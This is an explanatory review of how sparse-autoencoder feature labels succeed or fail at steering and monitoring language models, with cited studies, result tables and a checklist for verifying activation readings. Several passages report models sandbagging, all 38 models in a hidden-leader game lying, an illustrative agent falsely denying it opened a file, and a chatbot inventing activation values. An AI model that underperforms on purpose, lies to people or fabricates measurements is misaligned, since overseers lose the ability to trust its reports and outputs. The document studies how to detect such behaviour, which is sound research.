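The feature whose label nearly defines sandbagging came second to a control, by about seven questions in 1,000. None of the features raised accuracy clearly above chance. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right, which the formula counts as a recovery of 22%. Steering may have only disrupted the model's ability to pick wrong answers on purpose, without making it try to answer correctly. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the features may have merely added targeted noise.

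A comparison with random features would help test this, but the experiment doesn't include one. The researchers also chose the controls by label, so a wrong or incomplete label could have put a relevant feature among them. For instance, a feature for problems about random selection might affect how a model chooses between options. Steering in random directions of matched size would have avoided this problem.

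The same paper did use random controls for detection. A linear probe distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random probes and 0.584 for a rule based on prompt length. But steering with probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy.

An accurate label can also lead to poor steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature that fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying another feature made the model write about hair, although the tokens that feature promoted did not match the tokens that activated it. Few features scored highly on both responding to a set of words and promoting them.

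Arad and colleagues propose a quick check, which is to amplify a feature on a neutral prompt and see whether its favoured tokens become more likely. On the AxBench steering benchmark, keeping only features with a clear effect raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The unfiltered scores were already higher than AxBench's original ones, so the filter explains only part of the improvement over the original scores.

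### Monitoring by label

Labels can also fail in monitoring. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game in which the model secretly led one team and could win by lying about it. All 38 lied at least once. In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

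DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features with labels related to deception, and the model kept lying. Suppressing features for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and some models played the game only a few times.

The labels on the silent features may still be correct. A feature that fires on stories of betrayal fits the label "deception and betrayal", but a model can lie in a sentence that isn't about betrayal. Using the feature as a lie detector assumes that it also fires when the model itself lies, which the label doesn't imply.

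Better labels might not be enough to make SAE features the best choice for detecting lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that classifiers trained on Gemma 2 27B's SAE features generally did no better than ones trained on its full activations.

Choosing features by measured activations, without labels, seems to work better for detection than for steering. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts. The agents wrote their own test passages and received measured activations from Gemma 2 9B. The evaluation included near misses, such as English text about Portuguese when the concept was Portuguese. The best agent's features separated each concept from other text almost as well as features chosen by experts, with an average AUC of about 0.96 compared with 0.99.

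For steering, a judge scored each output from 0 to 4 on how strongly it expressed the concept. Tan and colleagues counted only the improvement over unsteered text or text steered in a random direction, whichever scored higher. The best agent's features gained about 1.3 points, and the reference features gained 2.3. Part of this gap may reflect how the experts chose the reference features, since some came from public presets for steering. The agents also often misread their own measurements, so they could reach unsound conclusions even with access to real activations.

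### Faults of the SAE and faults of the description

A label can be wrong because the explainer missed a pattern or because the feature has no clear pattern to find. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that helps researchers distinguish these cases, and applies it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the tool shows passages from the whole range of activation strengths, descriptions by three language models and three scores for each description.

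In the first of three stages, the user compares pairs of features with similar directions, because some faults don't show when each feature is viewed alone. For example, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but another fired on "state". Each description could be accurate, yet the boundary between the features makes little sense. In the second stage, the user decides whether a feature's descriptions fit its passages. If they don't, the user decides in the third stage whether the explainers missed something or the passages have no common pattern.

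Three interpretability researchers each used the tool for about two hours, with these results:

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | SAE fault: two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-explained | The descriptions fit the passages | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | Description fault: a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending, is missing | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
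| Missed context | Description fault: a shared topic, domain or tone is missing | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | SAE fault: the passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

On these figures, the SAE accounts for far more failures than the explainers do, so retraining it would help more than rewriting the explainers' instructions. But each expert gave a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand. A classifier assigned the rest using summary statistics such as description scores and activation strengths. Among the hand-labeled features, 18% to 24% were noisy, compared with 43% to 46% in the complete results. The tool did not choose the hand-labeled features at random, so neither range is a dependable estimate for the whole SAE.

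Kim and colleagues checked the categories against a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled after consulting a language model's judgments. The experts' own labels had an average F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five categories, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The reference set contained many difficult cases, which probably lowered the classifier's results.

Human judgment did help to catch noisy features. A baseline using only automatic scores and similarity thresholds found 10% of them and misclassified 58% as well-explained, while experts found 67% to 87% in their sessions. A feature may also look noisy because its pattern lies in what it promotes, as with the feature for words about reputation that Paulo and colleagues found. The researchers suggest that such features may need a separate category.

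The order in which people read the evidence also mattered. One expert read the descriptions before the passages and later had to reverse three judgments. The two who formed their own ideas first did not have this problem. Neuronpedia places its labels at the top left of the page, so its readers may make the same mistake unless they deliberately start with the passages.

### Readings produced without activations

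Some tools could display feature readings without measuring anything. Consider an invented program that searches for the words "deception", "deceive", "lie", "lying" and "mislead". It divides the number of matches by the number of words and displays the result as "Gemma 2 9B, deception feature":

| Text | Displayed activation | Is the writer deceiving anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| The magician's deception delighted the crowd. | 0.17 | No |
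| The keys lie on the table. | 0.17 | No |
| I never opened the file. (An AI agent writes this after opening it.) | 0 | Yes |

If the user selects Llama instead of Gemma, the program changes the name on the screen and displays the same numbers.

The program's display is false because it misstates where its numbers came from. The accuracy of the readings doesn't prove whether they are real. A real SAE feature might also make the errors in the table, firing on the magician and missing the lie about the file, much as the labelled features did in the secret-leader game. And a fake reading can be accurate, since the rule for Arabic script tracked a real feature fairly closely using only the text.

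A chatbot can produce a more convincing imitation. Suppose someone asks which Gemma features are active in a paragraph about software, and the chatbot answers "feature 20156, dashboard, 3.4". The feature number and label match a real entry on Neuronpedia, which the chatbot could have learned from public web pages. Looking up the feature would seem to confirm the answer, even though the chatbot invented the activation of 3.4. If the chatbot had called a program that ran Gemma and its SAE, the same answer could be a measurement. Unlike this chatbot, the trained verbalizers in the previous section at least receive an activation.

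A limited search of research papers found no documented case of a chatbot or coding agent presenting invented numbers as SAE activations. These examples are therefore constructed and can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on parts of language models and explained what each part did. For six tasks, its explanations were fairly close to those published by human researchers. But Claude showed signs of having memorized at least one of the published analyses and could guess other answers from superficial clues. Although it did run the experiments, making 6,382 real tool calls, a correct explanation did not show that it had reached the answer through them.

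### Checking where a reading came from

A few questions can expose a stand-in:

- Which model, layer, dictionary and feature number produced the reading? Neuronpedia's pages give all of these. A label alone isn't enough, because different dictionaries can contain features with the same label.
- Does the reading change when the model's weights do? A keyword count will stay exactly the same.
- Can someone else reproduce the raw activation, and then the feature's strength, from the same text?

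To answer the second question, the tester should keep the text and the SAE the same, replace the model's weights with random ones and compare individual readings. Heap and colleagues instead trained new SAEs for their random networks and compared average scores. If the SAE stays the same, the feature strengths on a given passage should usually change a lot. But a change is only weak evidence that a reading is real, because a chatbot could invent a new number for each model. Asking the same question twice might expose the chatbot, but not the keyword program, which always gives the same answer.

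Reproducing the activation is a stronger test. It requires the exact model version, the complete text with any special tokens, and the SAE's weights. A mismatch may have an innocent cause. Chen's recalculated values hardly matched Neuronpedia's until the text began with the right token. Stored values can also be legitimate, since Neuronpedia saves activations from some searches and steering runs to reload them without running the model again.

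Reproduction becomes harder when a service closes. The sandbagging experiment used Goodfire's online interface and identified its 15 features by label, without giving their numbers. Goodfire has deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. DeLeeuw and colleagues downloaded a Goodfire dictionary for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but it came without labels. Someone with such a copy could calculate activations but might not know which feature to check.

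### What a text classifier is good for

The keyword program would be acceptable if it were called a word counter. As a text classifier, it needs no access to a model's weights, so it also works on closed models and human-written text. It can find passages worth examining with an SAE or flag conversations for a person to read. Researchers can measure its sensitivity and precision on labelled examples, as they would for any other classifier.

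A keyword stand-in is also a useful baseline for detectors that read activations, as word counts were in AxBench. A feature that can't beat such a baseline may still be real, but the test gives no reason to prefer the feature for detecting the concept.

More capable text-only tools can help predict what a model will do. Barez and colleagues discuss agents that study a model only through its behaviour. Such an agent doesn't explain the model's internal mechanisms, but its explanations are valuable if they correctly predict behaviour in new cases. If an AI agent says it never opened a file, checking that statement against the log of its actions would be a better way to detect a lie than using a keyword list or a feature labelled "deception".
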